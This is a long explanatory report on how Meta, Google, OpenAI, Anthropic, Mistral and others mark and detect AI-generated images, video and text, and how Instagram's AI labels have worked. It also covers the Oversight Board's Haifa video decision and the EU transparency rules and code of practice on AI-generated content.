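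Even a low error rate can be too high when the result is an accusation. The Mozilla Foundation's *Navigating the information ecosystem in the age of generative AI* gives the example of a tool that correctly identifies 99% of human-written essays, and so falsely accuses one honest student in a hundred. In the example with 5% AI content, the platform would have to cut its false positive rate from 5% to about 0.5%, without missing more AI content, for 90% of its flags to be correct.

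### What Meta has said about its classifiers

Meta has discussed classifiers since February 2024. The Decoder's *Meta introduces "Imagined with AI" labels for AI-generated content* reported that the company was working on more advanced classifiers to recognise AI content automatically. At the time, Meta asked users to disclose realistic AI video and audio until detection methods matured.

Two years later, Meta was still relying on disclosure. In March 2026 the Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026) reported that Meta could apply its standard AI label automatically only to still images, and did so by reading metadata. The Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about content, was considering a fabricated video of destruction in Haifa that had received more than 700,000 views. A Meta classifier had flagged the post as possible misinformation, which is a separate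 question from whether it was made with AI, and no fact-checker reviewed it.

The Board recommended that Meta invest in stronger detection tools for images, audio and video, and publish data on their performance by language and country. Mansour reports in *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content* that Meta replied on 8 May that it was exploring better detection tools and more robust watermarks. This suggests that Meta did not consider its existing tools good enough, but it does not show that a general classifier was close to release. The systems Meta now uses internally to find unlabelled AI content may include such a classifier or depend on watermarks and metadata. Without error rates, outsiders cannot judge whether any Meta classifier would be good enough for a public tool.

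### Combining classifiers with watermarks

Srinivasan (2024), in *Detecting AI fingerprints*, considers watermarks more accurate than other approaches and harder to erase or forge. But a classifier can still examine a Muse Image picture that has lost its watermark.

Adding a second classifier often does not improve results. Yu and colleagues paired each of their ten classifiers with each of the eight general-purpose models and flagged a picture if either classified it as AI-made. Only 35 of the 80 pairs did better than the general-purpose model alone, because the extra false positives often outweighed the extra detections. A watermark check with a strict threshold adds almost no false positives, so it does not have this problem.

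In the example of 10,000 items, suppose that 200 of the 500 AI-made ones carry Meta's watermark and that the watermark detector finds 190 of them. If the platform then runs its classifier on everything else, the two methods together find 469 AI-made items, compared with 450 for the classifier alone. The gain is much larger with a weak classifier. At the average rates in *WildAIGC-Bench*, adding the watermark detector raises the total from 138 to about 276.

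The classifier's own flags are no more reliable when the platform also checks for a watermark. After the platform has set aside the 190 marked items, the stronger classifier flags 279 AI-made items and 475 real ones, so only 37% of its flags are correct. A combined tool should therefore show a watermark match and a classifier's estimate as separate results. If it merged them into a single "AI detected" message, users could not tell a nearly certain watermark match from a classifier flag that is wrong more often than right.

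## AI labels on Facebook, Instagram and Threads

Most people will encounter Meta's AI detection through the labels the company attaches to posts, which viewers can see without checking anything. To use the identification page, a person has to suspect a picture, save it and upload it.

The image-checking page looks for Content Seal, while the labels have depended mainly on metadata and on what the person posting declares. A picture can therefore test positive on the page and still appear on Instagram without a label. A picture from another company's generator may carry a label but not test positive, because it has no Content Seal.

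### From upload to label

When someone goes to post a picture on Instagram, the app first checks the file for signs of AI. KBY Technologies' *Instagram AI Label Rules*, a news article on Meta's policy as of December 2026, reports that detection depends on metadata in two industry standards, C2PA and IPTC. If the app finds signs of AI, it shows a notice before the post goes out. Users can tap the notice to see what the app found and, in some cases, which program left the signal. The app can also add an AI label automatically, which helps people who don't know that an editing program used AI on their photograph.

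If the file has no such metadata, the label depends largely on the person posting. Since 2 December, Meta has required a label on any AI-made picture that someone could reasonably mistake for a real photograph. Before that, the requirement covered only realistic video and audio. A Meta help page current in spring 2026 used a picture of a person riding a bull as an example of content that needed no label. Cartoons and other clearly stylised work are still exempt, as are minor edits such as beauty filters, background blur and colour correction.

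According to the help page, a post gets the "AI info" label if its metadata shows that AI created the content. If the metadata shows only that AI modified the content, viewers can find this information in the post's options menu. Meta may also automatically label pictures from its own tools. It has separate rules for advertisements.

When Meta detects realistic AI content without the required label, it notifies the creator and stops recommending the post in places such as Explore. Followers can still see the post, and the creator can add the label or request a review. Accounts that repeatedly leave out the label can stop being recommended altogether.

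Instagram says a label does not reduce a post's reach, so creators lose little by adding one unless they want viewers to believe a fake. People who want that are also the most likely to remove the metadata before posting.

Instagram has also introduced a "camera capture" label, which so far covers only photos and videos taken with its own camera. Most genuine photographs will not have the label, so its absence is not evidence that an image was made with AI.

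### The IPTC field and the signed C2PA record

The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC) sets technical standards for the news industry. One of its metadata fields, Digital Source Type, uses a term from a fixed list to record how a picture was made. The term for a picture made by a generative model is "trainedAlgorithmicMedia". According to IPTC, Meta AI writes this field in the file's XMP header, a block of text that can also hold a caption or copyright notice.

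A platform can read the field easily, because it only has to find the text and compare it with the list. But anyone with a metadata editor can change or delete the text without leaving a trace in the field.

OpenAI and Google use the same IPTC vocabulary but put it inside a C2PA manifest, the record that makes up a Content Credential. The manifest includes a hash, which is a short code calculated from the file's content. The company signs the manifest with a secret key. Software that reads the file recalculates the hash and checks the signature. If someone has changed the picture or the manifest without signing it again, the check fails.

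A valid C2PA record is therefore better evidence than the IPTC field of who described the picture as AI-made, but it is no harder to remove.

The signed record is also more complicated to read. OpenAI and Google use different versions of the C2PA specification, and IPTC found that Pinterest recognised OpenAI's but not Google's. IPTC recommends that AI tools write both the plain field and the signed record, which would give platforms two chances to find the information.

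### How the labels changed

The Decoder reported in February 2024 that Meta planned to put a visible "Imagined with AI" label, an invisible watermark and metadata on photorealistic pictures from its own generator. It also planned to label pictures from other companies' tools. That month, after a case about an edited video of President Biden, the Oversight Board recommended labelling misleading altered media instead of removing it. In May, Meta began labelling a wider range of content "Made with AI".

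Photographers soon objected. PetaPixel's *This is What Makes Instagram Flag Your Photo as ‘Made With AI’* (2024) reports that Instagram added the label to a beach photograph after a reporter removed a speck with Adobe's Generative Fill. Two older Photoshop tools could produce the same result without triggering the label. It depended on the tool used, but "Made with AI" seemed to describe the whole picture.

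Meta's Partnership on AI case study, *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, acknowledges that labels on minor edits surprised many creators. Meta changed the wording to "AI info". In September 2024 it announced another change, which PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024) described as less penalising for photographers who adjust real photos with AI. The rule that puts information about edits in the menu dates from this period.

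The menu is a poor place for information that viewers need. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) reports that over 29 days in October 2024, people saw "AI info" labels on more than 360 million pieces of content on Facebook, 330 million on Instagram and 730,000 on Threads. On Instagram, the labels appeared on screens more than a trillion times, but users tapped or otherwise acted on them only about 60 million times, about once in 17,000 views. If so few people open a label they can see, even fewer will probably search a menu for one. Meta did not give the total amount of AI content, so the figures don't show what share of it was labelled.

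In 2026, Meta extended labelling from posts to accounts. Social Media Today describes an optional "AI creator" label for people who regularly use AI tools. It marks a profile as posting content "generated or modified with AI", according to EMARKETER's *Instagram’s optional AI creator tags offer voluntary disclosure amid detection gaps*. That description could cover both a photographer who uses AI to retouch portraits and an account for an AI-generated person.

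Instagram later introduced a narrower label, "AI-generated profile", for accounts that feature an AI persona. MediaPost's *Instagram Limits Reach For Creator Profiles Without 'AI-Generated' Label* reports that this label affects reach, because Instagram does not recommend such accounts if they leave it off. Facebook's equivalent is "AI-generated Page", which Harrison Dupré says replaces the "AI creator" label there.

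### The Oversight Board's decision on the Haifa video

The fabricated Haifa video in the Oversight Board's March 2026 decision shows how a post could fail to get a label by any route. A user in the Philippines posted it on 15 June 2025, two days into the war between Israel and Iran. The Facebook page it appeared on had 161,000 followers and presented itself as a news outlet. Text over the ruined buildings began "Live now".

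Meta could automatically label only still images, so a video got a label only if the user declared it or Meta's policy staff decided to add one. The user did not declare the video. Six people reported the post nine times in total, but Meta's automated systems did not prioritise it for human review.

The news agency AFP had already identified a very similar TikTok video as AI-generated. Meta can copy a fact-checker's rating to other posts only if they are identical or nearly identical. The Oversight Board suggests that the added text may have prevented a match.

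Meta also has two stronger labels, "High Risk" and "High Risk AI", for altered content that is particularly likely to deceive the public about something important. Only its in-house policy teams can apply them. After the Board selected the case, these teams examined the Haifa video and decided that too much time had passed for a label to be useful.

The Board ruled that the video should have had a "High Risk AI" label. By then, the video was gone because the Board's questions had led Meta to investigate the page and disable three accounts for breaking other rules, which removed both the page and the video. The Board had also found other versions circulating on Meta's platforms without labels weeks after the original post.

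The decision also criticised how Meta used metadata to mark the output of its own AI tools. The Board was concerned by reports that Meta applied C2PA standards inconsistently, and cited a study that found Content Credentials on only some of the images and videos from Meta's tools. Invisible watermarks came up in one of the Board's seven recommendations, which the table shows next to the response that Mansour, the Board's co-chair, describes.

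| Recommendation to Meta | Meta's response on 8 May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Write a separate set of rules for AI-generated content | Declined |
| Stop depending on outside partners to spot dangerous misinformation in a crisis | Already part of its work, according to Meta |
| Use Content Credentials widely and show them to users | Partly implemented |
| Invest in stronger detection tools | Partly implemented |
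| Attach provenance information and invisible watermarks to Meta AI's output | Partly implemented |
| Apply the two "High Risk" labels much more often | Assessing feasibility |
| Explain the penalties for not declaring AI content | Assessing feasibility |

The Board's rulings on individual posts are binding, but its recommendations are not. Mansour says some earlier recommendations were under feasibility assessment for more than two years.

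Meta has since done part of what the Board asked. Content Seal covers some of Meta AI's output but does not provide the Content Credentials the Board also wanted. The December rules also make the penalties clearer. Meta had previously told the Board that it penalised undeclared content only after repeated failures and a staff review.

The new penalty might not have limited the spread of the Haifa video. Meta would first have had to detect that the video was AI-made, and a copy taken from TikTok might have had no useful metadata. Some Board members also wanted Meta to reduce the reach of labelled deceptive content. The December rule applies to missing labels, so a fabricated war video labelled "AI info" can still appear in recommendations unless another rule prevents it.

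### Indicator's audit of five platforms

Indicator, a publication about online deception, tested the labels in March 2026 for its article *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*. Its reporter made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on five platforms that had promised to label AI content. Instagram did worst, labelling 15 of 105 images, or 14%.

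The table combines Indicator's overall results with IPTC's account of which companies' content each platform recognised. A dash means IPTC does not mention that combination.

| Platform | Share labelled | From Meta AI | From OpenAI | From Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | None | All | All |
| Pinterest | 67% | Recognised | All | Not recognised |
| YouTube | About 50% | Not recognised | All | – |
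| TikTok | About a third | Not recognised | – | – |
| Instagram | 14% of images | Some | Probably none | Probably none |

Much of the difference comes from which metadata each platform reads. IPTC concludes that LinkedIn read C2PA metadata but not the plain IPTC field, while Instagram appeared to read the IPTC field but not C2PA. Instagram would therefore recognise Meta AI's pictures but miss those from OpenAI and Google, even though their files contained signed records. Meta is on the steering committee of C2PA, the group behind that standard, but Indicator found that content from meta.ai did not seem to carry Content Credentials.

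Instagram apparently missed many images made with Meta AI too. LinkedIn labelled 67% of the test material, which was everything from Google and OpenAI and nothing from Meta. This suggests that about a third of the material came from Meta. If the same was true of the 105 images on Instagram, about 35 came from Meta AI and Instagram labelled at most 15 of them (43%), though this is only a rough estimate.

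One possible cause is that the IPTC field disappeared before Instagram could read it. Indicator found that results depended partly on the upload device, and a phone or app may drop metadata when it saves a new copy of a picture.

Every platform except Instagram correctly labelled a larger share of AI content than it had in Indicator's similar audit the previous October. David Evan Harris, who helped write California's AI Transparency Act, told Indicator that the results showed companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously". That is harsh on LinkedIn, which missed only Meta's content, but reasonable for Instagram, because Meta had promised two years earlier to label pictures from other companies.

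These results may be out of date for Instagram. The audit predates Muse Image and Content Seal, and Meta's policy page now lists C2PA among the standards it uses for detection. Meta may have started reading C2PA records since March, or the page may describe a system that still works unreliably. Repeating the audit would help settle this, but no repeat is known.

### Wrong labels in September and a new penalty in December

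In September 2026, The Verge reported that users had complained for several weeks about Meta automatically adding an "AI Content" label to images they had not made or edited with generative AI. Users also complained that actual AI images went unlabelled. The opening of The Verge's article appears in AInauten's *Instagram’s AI detection is a mess (again)*.

gen-ai.news' *Instagram’s AI detection is a mess (again)* (2026), a summary of the same article, gives the example of Canva, a design program whose background remover triggered the label. Qué!'s *Etiquetas de IA en Instagram* (2026) made the same two criticisms on 4 September. This is evidence that the errors happened, but since it consists of users' complaints, it gives no idea of how common they were.

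Metadata could explain both kinds of error. Canva may record the use of an AI tool when it removes a background, as Photoshop did when a photographer removed a speck of dust. An AI picture with no metadata would go undetected. But a classifier could also make both errors, and gen-ai.news says the cause was unclear.

According to Meta's help page, information about AI edits belongs in the menu, so if metadata was the cause, it is odd that the label appeared on the posts themselves. Canva's files may have described the pictures as AI-created, or Meta's software may have misread the files.

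Without an error rate, the summary cannot support its claim that such errors leave Instagram worse off than if it had no labels. But there is a real risk that people who see labels on some AI pictures will assume the unlabelled ones are genuine. Maurice Jakesch, a computational social scientist at Bauhaus University in Weimar, told Indicator that inconsistent labelling "may have unexpected consequences on online trust".

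Since December, a mistake by Meta can also reduce a creator's audience. Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, expects that stricter enforcement could produce more false positives. Instagram warns that its systems "may not always get this right" and offers a review. KBY Technologies cites a report that most reviews should finish within a few days. That may be soon enough for a portrait photographer, but a news photograph could lose most of its potential audience in that time.

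Reports differ on how Instagram finds the content it penalises. *Instagram出手整治逼真AI内容* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, says that Instagram previously relied mainly on declarations and metadata but now uses an automatic system to recognise unlabelled AI content. It does not explain how the system works. But KBY Technologies reports that Meta's policy page states that detection depends on metadata.

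If KBY Technologies is right, anybody can avoid the penalty by posting a screenshot, so the rule will mostly catch people who forgot to add a label. A classifier could also find some deliberate fakes, but it would wrongly restrict some real photographs.

### Whether Content Seal triggers a label

It is not known whether Instagram, Facebook or Threads checks for Content Seal when somebody posts a picture. Meta has made no known statement that they do, and KBY Technologies' account of the policy mentions only C2PA and IPTC. Meta's help page says that content from its own AI tools may be labeled automatically, but the IPTC field would be enough to trigger the label.

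Meta's record with earlier watermarks is a reason for doubt. In 2024, Meta promised an invisible watermark for Meta AI's photorealistic pictures. If Instagram had been using a reliable one for labels in March 2026, it should have recognised nearly all of Meta's pictures in Indicator's audit. Meta also said in November 2025 that it was using watermarks to detect AI-generated video on its platforms, but four months later the Board reported that Meta could not label video automatically. Evidently, Meta can have a working detector in one part of the company without using it for labels.

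A screenshot of a Muse Image picture loses the IPTC field, but the Content Seal watermark survived screenshots in Engadget's trial. If Instagram checked for the watermark, it could label the screenshot even if the person posting it didn't disclose that the image was AI-generated.

Instagram could not choose the right label from the watermark alone, because invented scenes and retouched photographs both carry it. Meta's rules require a label on an invented scene that looks real but may exempt a retouched photograph. Unless the watermark's payload records the difference, automatic labels based on Content Seal could repeat the mistake that annoyed photographers in 2024.

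An outsider could test for a connection by posting screenshots of realistic Muse Image pictures, and of similar pictures from a generator that adds no watermark, without declaring either set as AI-generated. If Instagram labelled only the Muse Image pictures, it would probably be reading Content Seal. If it labelled both sets equally often, a classifier would be the more likely explanation. Nobody is known to have published such a test.

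## How Google's, OpenAI's and other companies' detectors compare

Meta's identification page recognises only Meta's own watermark, so someone who wants to know where a picture came from also has to try other companies' tools. Several of those tools opened or expanded in the second half of 2026.

The table shows the main public tools as of December 2026. It is based on the makers' descriptions in Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Mistral's *Content authenticity and detection tools for generative AI transparency*, and the help pages of Google and OpenAI. The details for TikTok and the file types for Meta come from the EBU. A dash means no statement is known.

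| Tool | Marks it reads | Media | Whose output it recognises | Where people use it | What the maker says about a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's identification page | Content Seal | Images; also accepts video and audio | Meta AI app and meta.ai | Web page | "Unlikely" that either service processed the image |
| Google's SynthID Detector | SynthID | Images, video, audio | Google, OpenAI, Nvidia, Kakao; Apple soon | Web page | – |
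| Google's Gemini | SynthID, C2PA | Images, video, audio | SynthID: Google only, as of August. C2PA: many companies | Chatbot | Google's AI did not make or edit it, but another company's may have |
| OpenAI's verification page | SynthID, C2PA | Images, audio, PDFs | OpenAI | Web page, API | OpenAI's tools may still have processed it |
| Anthropic's tools | C2PA, text watermark | Files; text for approved organisations | Claude | Web page for files, API for text | Claude may still have made it |
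| Mistral's verification page | C2PA, text watermark | Files, text | Mistral's products | Web page, API | Marked text can go undetected |
| TikTok's detector | C2PA, invisible watermark | Images, video | TikTok, CapCut and other ByteDance tools | Web page | ByteDance's tools may still have made it |

### SynthID as a shared watermark

Like Meta's Pixel Seal, SynthID uses a pair of neural networks for images. The main difference is that several companies use SynthID. Google started with its own generators, and OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Kakao have since adopted it. In May, 9to5Google also named ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, as a partner.

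Google limited the SynthID Detector to a group of testers for more than a year. It opened the tool to everyone on 7 October, as the company announced in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026). In *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, Simons (2026) describes a SynthID mark as almost a guarantee that AI generated the file. This is a slight overstatement, because Google also marks pictures that its AI has only edited.

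Gemini can check for SynthID too, but in August it detected the watermark only in content from Google's own tools, although other companies had already adopted SynthID. Google may have changed this since. Gemini also reads Content Credentials from any product on C2PA's conforming list, if they use version 2.2 or later of the standard. Google allows about 10 image checks in 24 hours, and Meta also sets a daily limit.

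Gemini can report that a result is unclear, which Meta's page does not appear to do. Google says this commonly happens because the picture has too little detail to hold a watermark or the edit was too small. For example, a street photograph might not carry a readable mark if Google's AI removed only one lamp post. For videos, Gemini identifies the parts where it found the watermark.

Google is less cautious than the other companies about negative results. According to its help page, a missing SynthID watermark means that the picture "wasn't created or edited by Google AI". But Google accepts on the same page that the watermark may not survive many alterations, so the statement cannot always be true. The EBU saw the detector miss a photograph of a screen showing a Google AI picture, and it warns that people have made tools they claim can remove SynthID. Constantin (2026), in *Google opens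 SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio*, also cautions that the detector cannot catch every AI fake.

### How OpenAI combines SynthID with Content Credentials

OpenAI has attached C2PA Content Credentials to its pictures since 2024 and began adding SynthID watermarks in May 2026. Its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that the company uses both because metadata holds more detail and a watermark is more likely to survive copying.

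OpenAI's page checks for both marks and gives a positive result if it finds either. A picture downloaded from ChatGPT today carries both, while a screenshot of it carries only SynthID. A screenshot of a ChatGPT picture from 2025 has neither, because OpenAI had not yet begun watermarking images.

Checking metadata as well as the watermark adds little once a picture has circulated for a while. Suppose reposting removes the metadata from 90% of pictures and ruins the watermark in 20%. If the two losses are independent, 18% of pictures lose both, so checking both reduces the miss rate only from 20% to 18%. Metadata is more useful when somebody has the original file, as a newspaper might when a source emails it a picture.

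OpenAI and Google both use the SynthID watermark, but OpenAI's page recognises only OpenAI's output. A picture from Gemini should therefore test negative there and positive on Google's SynthID Detector. OpenAI's software must have some way to distinguish the company's own SynthID marks from others, but OpenAI does not explain it.

OpenAI also lets developers run checks from their own software through an API. The checks are free, and newsrooms, fact-checkers and researchers can apply for higher limits. Meta is not known to offer anything similar.

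### Files from Claude and Mistral

Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, attaches Content Credentials to files and puts watermarks only in text. Mistral, a French AI company, says it does much the same. Taking a screenshot of an image from either company may therefore remove its only mark.

Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude* has the advantage of privacy, since it runs in the user's browser and the file never leaves the device. Anthropic can offer this because reading a signed record requires no secret, whereas Meta has to keep its extractor away from attackers. A journalist with a confidential picture may therefore be able to use Anthropic's tool but not Meta's.

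A positive result from Anthropic or Mistral is weak evidence of who created the content. Claude may only have converted someone else's file. Mistral marks nearly all output from its chatbot, Vibe, including output from other companies' models hosted there. Marking is off by default for developers who build on Mistral's models, so a negative result doesn't rule out those models.

### How a text watermark works

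A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It gives every possible next token a probability and chooses one partly at random. A text watermark uses a secret key to influence these choices slightly. Mistral describes the result as a statistical signal that readers cannot perceive. Its detector calculates how much of the signal each token contains, and the evidence builds up over the text.

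OpenAI's method, textGrain, does this without making any word more common overall. Suppose a model is equally likely to write "begin" or "start". The software creates one set of probabilities that gives "begin" 60% and "start" 40%, and another that reverses them, so each word still averages 50%. The secret key determines which set the model uses at that point. A reader sees an ordinary mixture of the two words, but a detector with the key can work out which word was more likely at each point and check how often the model chose it.

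Longer marked texts are easier to recognise, for the same reason that a long payload helps with pictures. In the example, the favoured word appears 60% of the time in marked text and 50% in other text. To wrongly flag no more than 1% of unmarked texts, the detector must find at least 34 favoured words among 50 choices, or 224 among 400. It would then recognise about 16% of marked texts with 50 choices and about 95% of those with 400.

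Detection also depends on the model having some choice of words. If half of the 400 words had no plausible alternative, they would match the key only by chance, and the detection rate would fall to about 36%. This is why computer code, exact quotations and answers to mathematics problems are hard to mark. Anthropic also warns that text from Claude Sonnet 4.6 may not reliably carry the watermark if a developer changes the settings that control randomness.

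OpenAI's own tests of textGrain produced modest results. The company used 500 prompts in each of the EU's 24 official languages and set the false positive rate at 1%. The share of marked texts that the detector recognised ranged from 42.2% in Romanian to 69.0% in Spanish. A stronger setting improved detection in the languages that had scored below 60%. Researchers often use a much stricter false positive rate, one in a million, for image watermarks.

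Mistral warns about both kinds of error and says its detector may flag a whole document when AI wrote only part of it. A student who pasted one marked paragraph into a long essay could therefore get the same result as one who generated the entire essay.

Access to text detectors varies more than access to image detectors. Mistral's text detector is on a public page. Anthropic's is in a private preview for groups such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and educational organisations, while OpenAI accepts applications mainly from institutions that study the technology. OpenAI marks ChatGPT's text only in the EU, so the lack of a mark in an essay from Canada is little evidence that ChatGPT didn't write it. Meta has an open-source text watermark called TextSeal, but Meta's identification page is not known to check text.

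### A picture that tests negative everywhere

Suppose somebody receives a picture of a collapsed bridge in a messaging app, checks it with every tool in the table, and gets only negative results.

This makes it very unlikely that the picture is an untouched, recent download from Meta AI, Gemini or ChatGPT. However, a picture from a messaging app has often been copied and cropped several times. Copying may have removed the metadata, so the negative results for Claude and Mistral provide almost no evidence. The Meta result is weak evidence if somebody has cropped the picture. For a ChatGPT picture, negative results from the SynthID Detector and OpenAI's page are not independent evidence, because both tools check for the same watermark and damage that hides it from one will probably hide it from the other.

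The picture could also come from a source that the tools do not cover. Someone may have made it with Muse Image in WhatsApp or Instagram Stories, which Content Seal may not cover. OpenAI's current marking does not cover pictures that developers make through its API with gpt-image-1, which OpenAI is about to retire. Someone may also have run an open-source generator with its watermark switched off, or built the scene in Photoshop without AI.

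A numerical example shows how much difference the gaps in coverage make. Imagine 100 pictures like this one:

| Origin | Pictures | Share the tools recognise | Pictures left after the checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not AI-made | 40 | 0% | 40 |
| Google or OpenAI | 20 | 90% | 2 |
| Meta AI | 10 | 45% | 5.5 |
| Generators that add no mark | 30 | 0% | 30 |

The 45% is Reuters' result for cropped Muse Image pictures, and the other figures are assumptions. The chance that a picture is AI-made is 60% before the checks and still 48% among the 77.5 pictures with only negative results. Perfect detectors would lower the second figure to 43%, so better watermarks would change it much less than getting more generators to use them.

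The best next step would be to look for an earlier copy of the picture, which might still have its metadata. A general metadata viewer could also show the IPTC field that Meta AI writes, which the makers of these tools do not list among the marks their tools read. If there is no earlier copy, the bridge's location and local news reports are likely to be more useful than another detector.

### Whether Meta should have used SynthID

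In July, The Verge argued that Meta should have used Google's system, SynthID. Its writer, who regularly examines AI labels, had little confidence in Content Seal and pointed out that more established systems existed. The writer said Content Seal sounded like a "less accessible and reliable version of SynthID". The Verge had also criticized the alternatives in May. techyes' copy of that article, *Google synthid c2pa content credentials ai labelling efforts*, describes SynthID as harder to strip out than C2PA metadata but more limited in reach.

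The complaint about access was only partly fair in July, when Meta's page was open to the public and the SynthID Detector was still restricted to testers. Other people could check for SynthID in Gemini, but even in August Gemini did not recognise other companies' SynthID marks. Even with SynthID, Meta would probably have needed its own page, as OpenAI did. The complaint became much stronger in October, when Google opened a page that covers several companies, because people could check for Meta's pictures there too if Meta used SynthID.

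It is harder to judge whether Content Seal is less reliable, because no known independent test compares the companies' detectors on equivalent pictures with the same edits. The EBU's overview compares the tools and includes remarks from its own trials, but gives no error rates. The Reuters test covered only Meta's tool, and GDN Online notes that Google and OpenAI also warn about the limits of theirs. The Verge could be right, but there is no published figure for SynthID to compare with Meta's 55% miss rate.

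A useful comparison could be small. Researchers could generate 100 pictures with each company's tool from the same prompts and crop them all to the same share of their area. If one detector missed 55% and another 35%, the difference would be too large to put down to chance. They would also need real photographs to measure false positives. Daily limits would slow the testing, since 100 image checks in Gemini would take about 10 days with one account.

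### Why Meta might prefer its own watermark

Meta gives no reason in its launch post for choosing Content Seal over SynthID. The closest explanation is about Video Seal and dates from December 2024, when Meta researcher Pierre Fernandez described problems with existing tools in comments reported in PC Gamer's *Meta's deepfake-fighting AI video watermarking tool is here*. He said some did not survive video compression well enough, some were too inefficient to run at scale, some were not open or reproducible, and others were adapted from image watermarks and worked poorly on video.

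Content Seal is proprietary, so openness cannot be the reason here. Efficiency is more plausible, because Meta had already built a system to watermark video at the scale of its platforms.

Other reasons for Meta to use its own watermark are inferences. Meta already had watermarks for images, video, audio and text, so adopting SynthID would have meant setting aside years of work. Having its own system lets Meta choose what the payload contains and change the design without asking a competitor. A separate watermark also limits the damage from an attack, because a method that removes SynthID from other companies' pictures might not work on Meta's.

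OpenAI also competes with Google, but it adopted SynthID for images and audio, which shows that rivalry need not prevent a shared watermark. For text, it built textGrain instead of using SynthID or TextSeal because it wanted more control over the balance between making the watermark easy to detect and keeping the model's answers varied. Meta may have wanted control over image watermarking for a similar reason, although it has not said so.

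Meta's users have to make an extra check because Content Seal, according to Engadget, is not compatible with SynthID or C2PA. For the SynthID Detector to read Meta's pictures, Meta would have to replace Content Seal or add a second watermark, and two watermarks in the same pixels can interfere with each other.

Adding Content Credentials would be easier, because a file can hold both them and a watermark. Meta could keep Content Seal and still let other companies' C2PA readers identify an original download from Meta AI. This would also be a step towards meeting the EU's deadline for making detectors work together. People would still need Meta's page to check a screenshot.

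## The legal duty to offer a free detector

European Union law requires companies to make the output of their AI systems detectable, but it does not mention a free detector. The requirement to offer one comes from a voluntary code of practice, which Meta signed in July 2026. California's law itself requires large AI companies to give the public a free detection tool.

### What Article 50 requires

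Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, sets transparency rules. Its second paragraph requires providers, the companies that offer AI systems under their own name, to mark the images, audio, video and text their systems produce in a way that software can read, so that the content is "detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The technology they use must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, taking into account costs and the state of the art.

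The article uses the word "detectable" without stating who must be able to run the check, what it may cost or which edits a mark has to survive.

The law has exceptions, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* give standard editing as an example. Meta says it marks pictures that its AI has only edited, so Content Seal may cover some pictures that the law exempts.

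A separate paragraph of the Act requires deployers, who use AI systems in their work, to tell viewers when a picture is a deepfake. The Decoder's *Muse Image is technically impressive* questioned whether an invisible watermark could satisfy this requirement, since people have to be able to recognise the label. It cannot, but it only has to meet the provider's separate duty to add a mark that software can read. An advertising agency that made a deepfake with Muse Image would still have to label it, even if Meta had already watermarked it.

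### What the code adds

Six independent experts wrote the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), which the Commission published on 10 June 2026. The code uses "will" for measures that signatories must carry out, and "encouraged" or "may" for optional ones. The table separates the main duties in the Act from those in the code.

| Duty | Source | Start date |
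|---|---|---|
| Mark AI output and make it detectable | Article 50(2) | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the EU market |
| Tell viewers about deepfakes | Article 50(4), for deployers | 2 August 2026 |
| Use both signed metadata and a watermark | Code | Same as Article 50(2) |
| Offer a free detector | Code | Same as Article 50(2) |
| Delete uploaded content after the check | Code | Same as Article 50(2) |
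| Make watermark detectors work together | Code | 2 February 2027 |

The December date comes from an amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July. The consolidated law in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* has the same dates. The extra four months apply only to marking and detection.

Providers do not have to retroactively mark content generated and made available before 2 August, according to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026). The identification page's failure to recognise older Meta AI pictures in Engadget's July trial is therefore not evidence of a breach.

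The European Commission's web page *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* says that the code adds no obligations to those in the Act. That is true in that no company has to sign, but one that doesn't must show that its own methods are adequate. The Commission warns that such a company may have to compare its methods with the code's measures and answer more requests for information. A provider without a free public detector would therefore have to explain why it doesn't offer one, even though the Act doesn't mention such a detector.

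According to Bontcheva and colleagues, following the code is not conclusive evidence that a company has complied with the law.

### Meta's signature

Meta announced on Tuesday 28 July that it was signing, and Reinisch wrote that it had confirmed the decision earlier that week. The Commission's deadline for joining the first list of signatories was 18:00 on Monday 27 July, so Meta probably confirmed on the last day. PPC Land (2026), a marketing trade publication, gives the deadline as 22 July, but the Commission's own page is the better source.

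The code has one section for providers and another for deployers. Meta is one of the 103 signatories of the provider section, along with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, according to the list that the European Commission (2026) updated on 18 November. It is not among the 219 signatories of the deployer section. A company has to accept a section as a whole, so Meta could not commit to the free detector without also committing to interoperability. Meta can withdraw its signature, but it would then lose the benefits of signing.

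In the announcement, Reinisch also warned that a "growing array of different labels and disclosures" could overwhelm people and make regulation more complicated for providers. The first concern is reasonable, but it has little to do with the section Meta signed, which mostly requires marks that people cannot see. The other section covers visible labels. The argument is stronger for detectors, because someone checking a single picture may now have to visit half a dozen companies' pages.

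A year earlier, Meta had refused to sign a different EU code, for general-purpose AI models. PPC Land reports that Meta objected to legal uncertainties and to measures it thought went beyond the Act. That code covers model documentation, copyright and large-scale risks, so Meta could reject it and accept the code on marking without contradicting itself.

### Signed metadata and a watermark

For images, audio and video that can circulate online, the code requires two marks, an invisible watermark and digitally signed metadata that includes the time where possible. Bontcheva and colleagues explain that no single technique yet meets all four of the Act's requirements. A company may use only one mark if it can prove that the mark works as well as both together. Companies may also store fingerprints of their pictures, but these are not enough by themselves.

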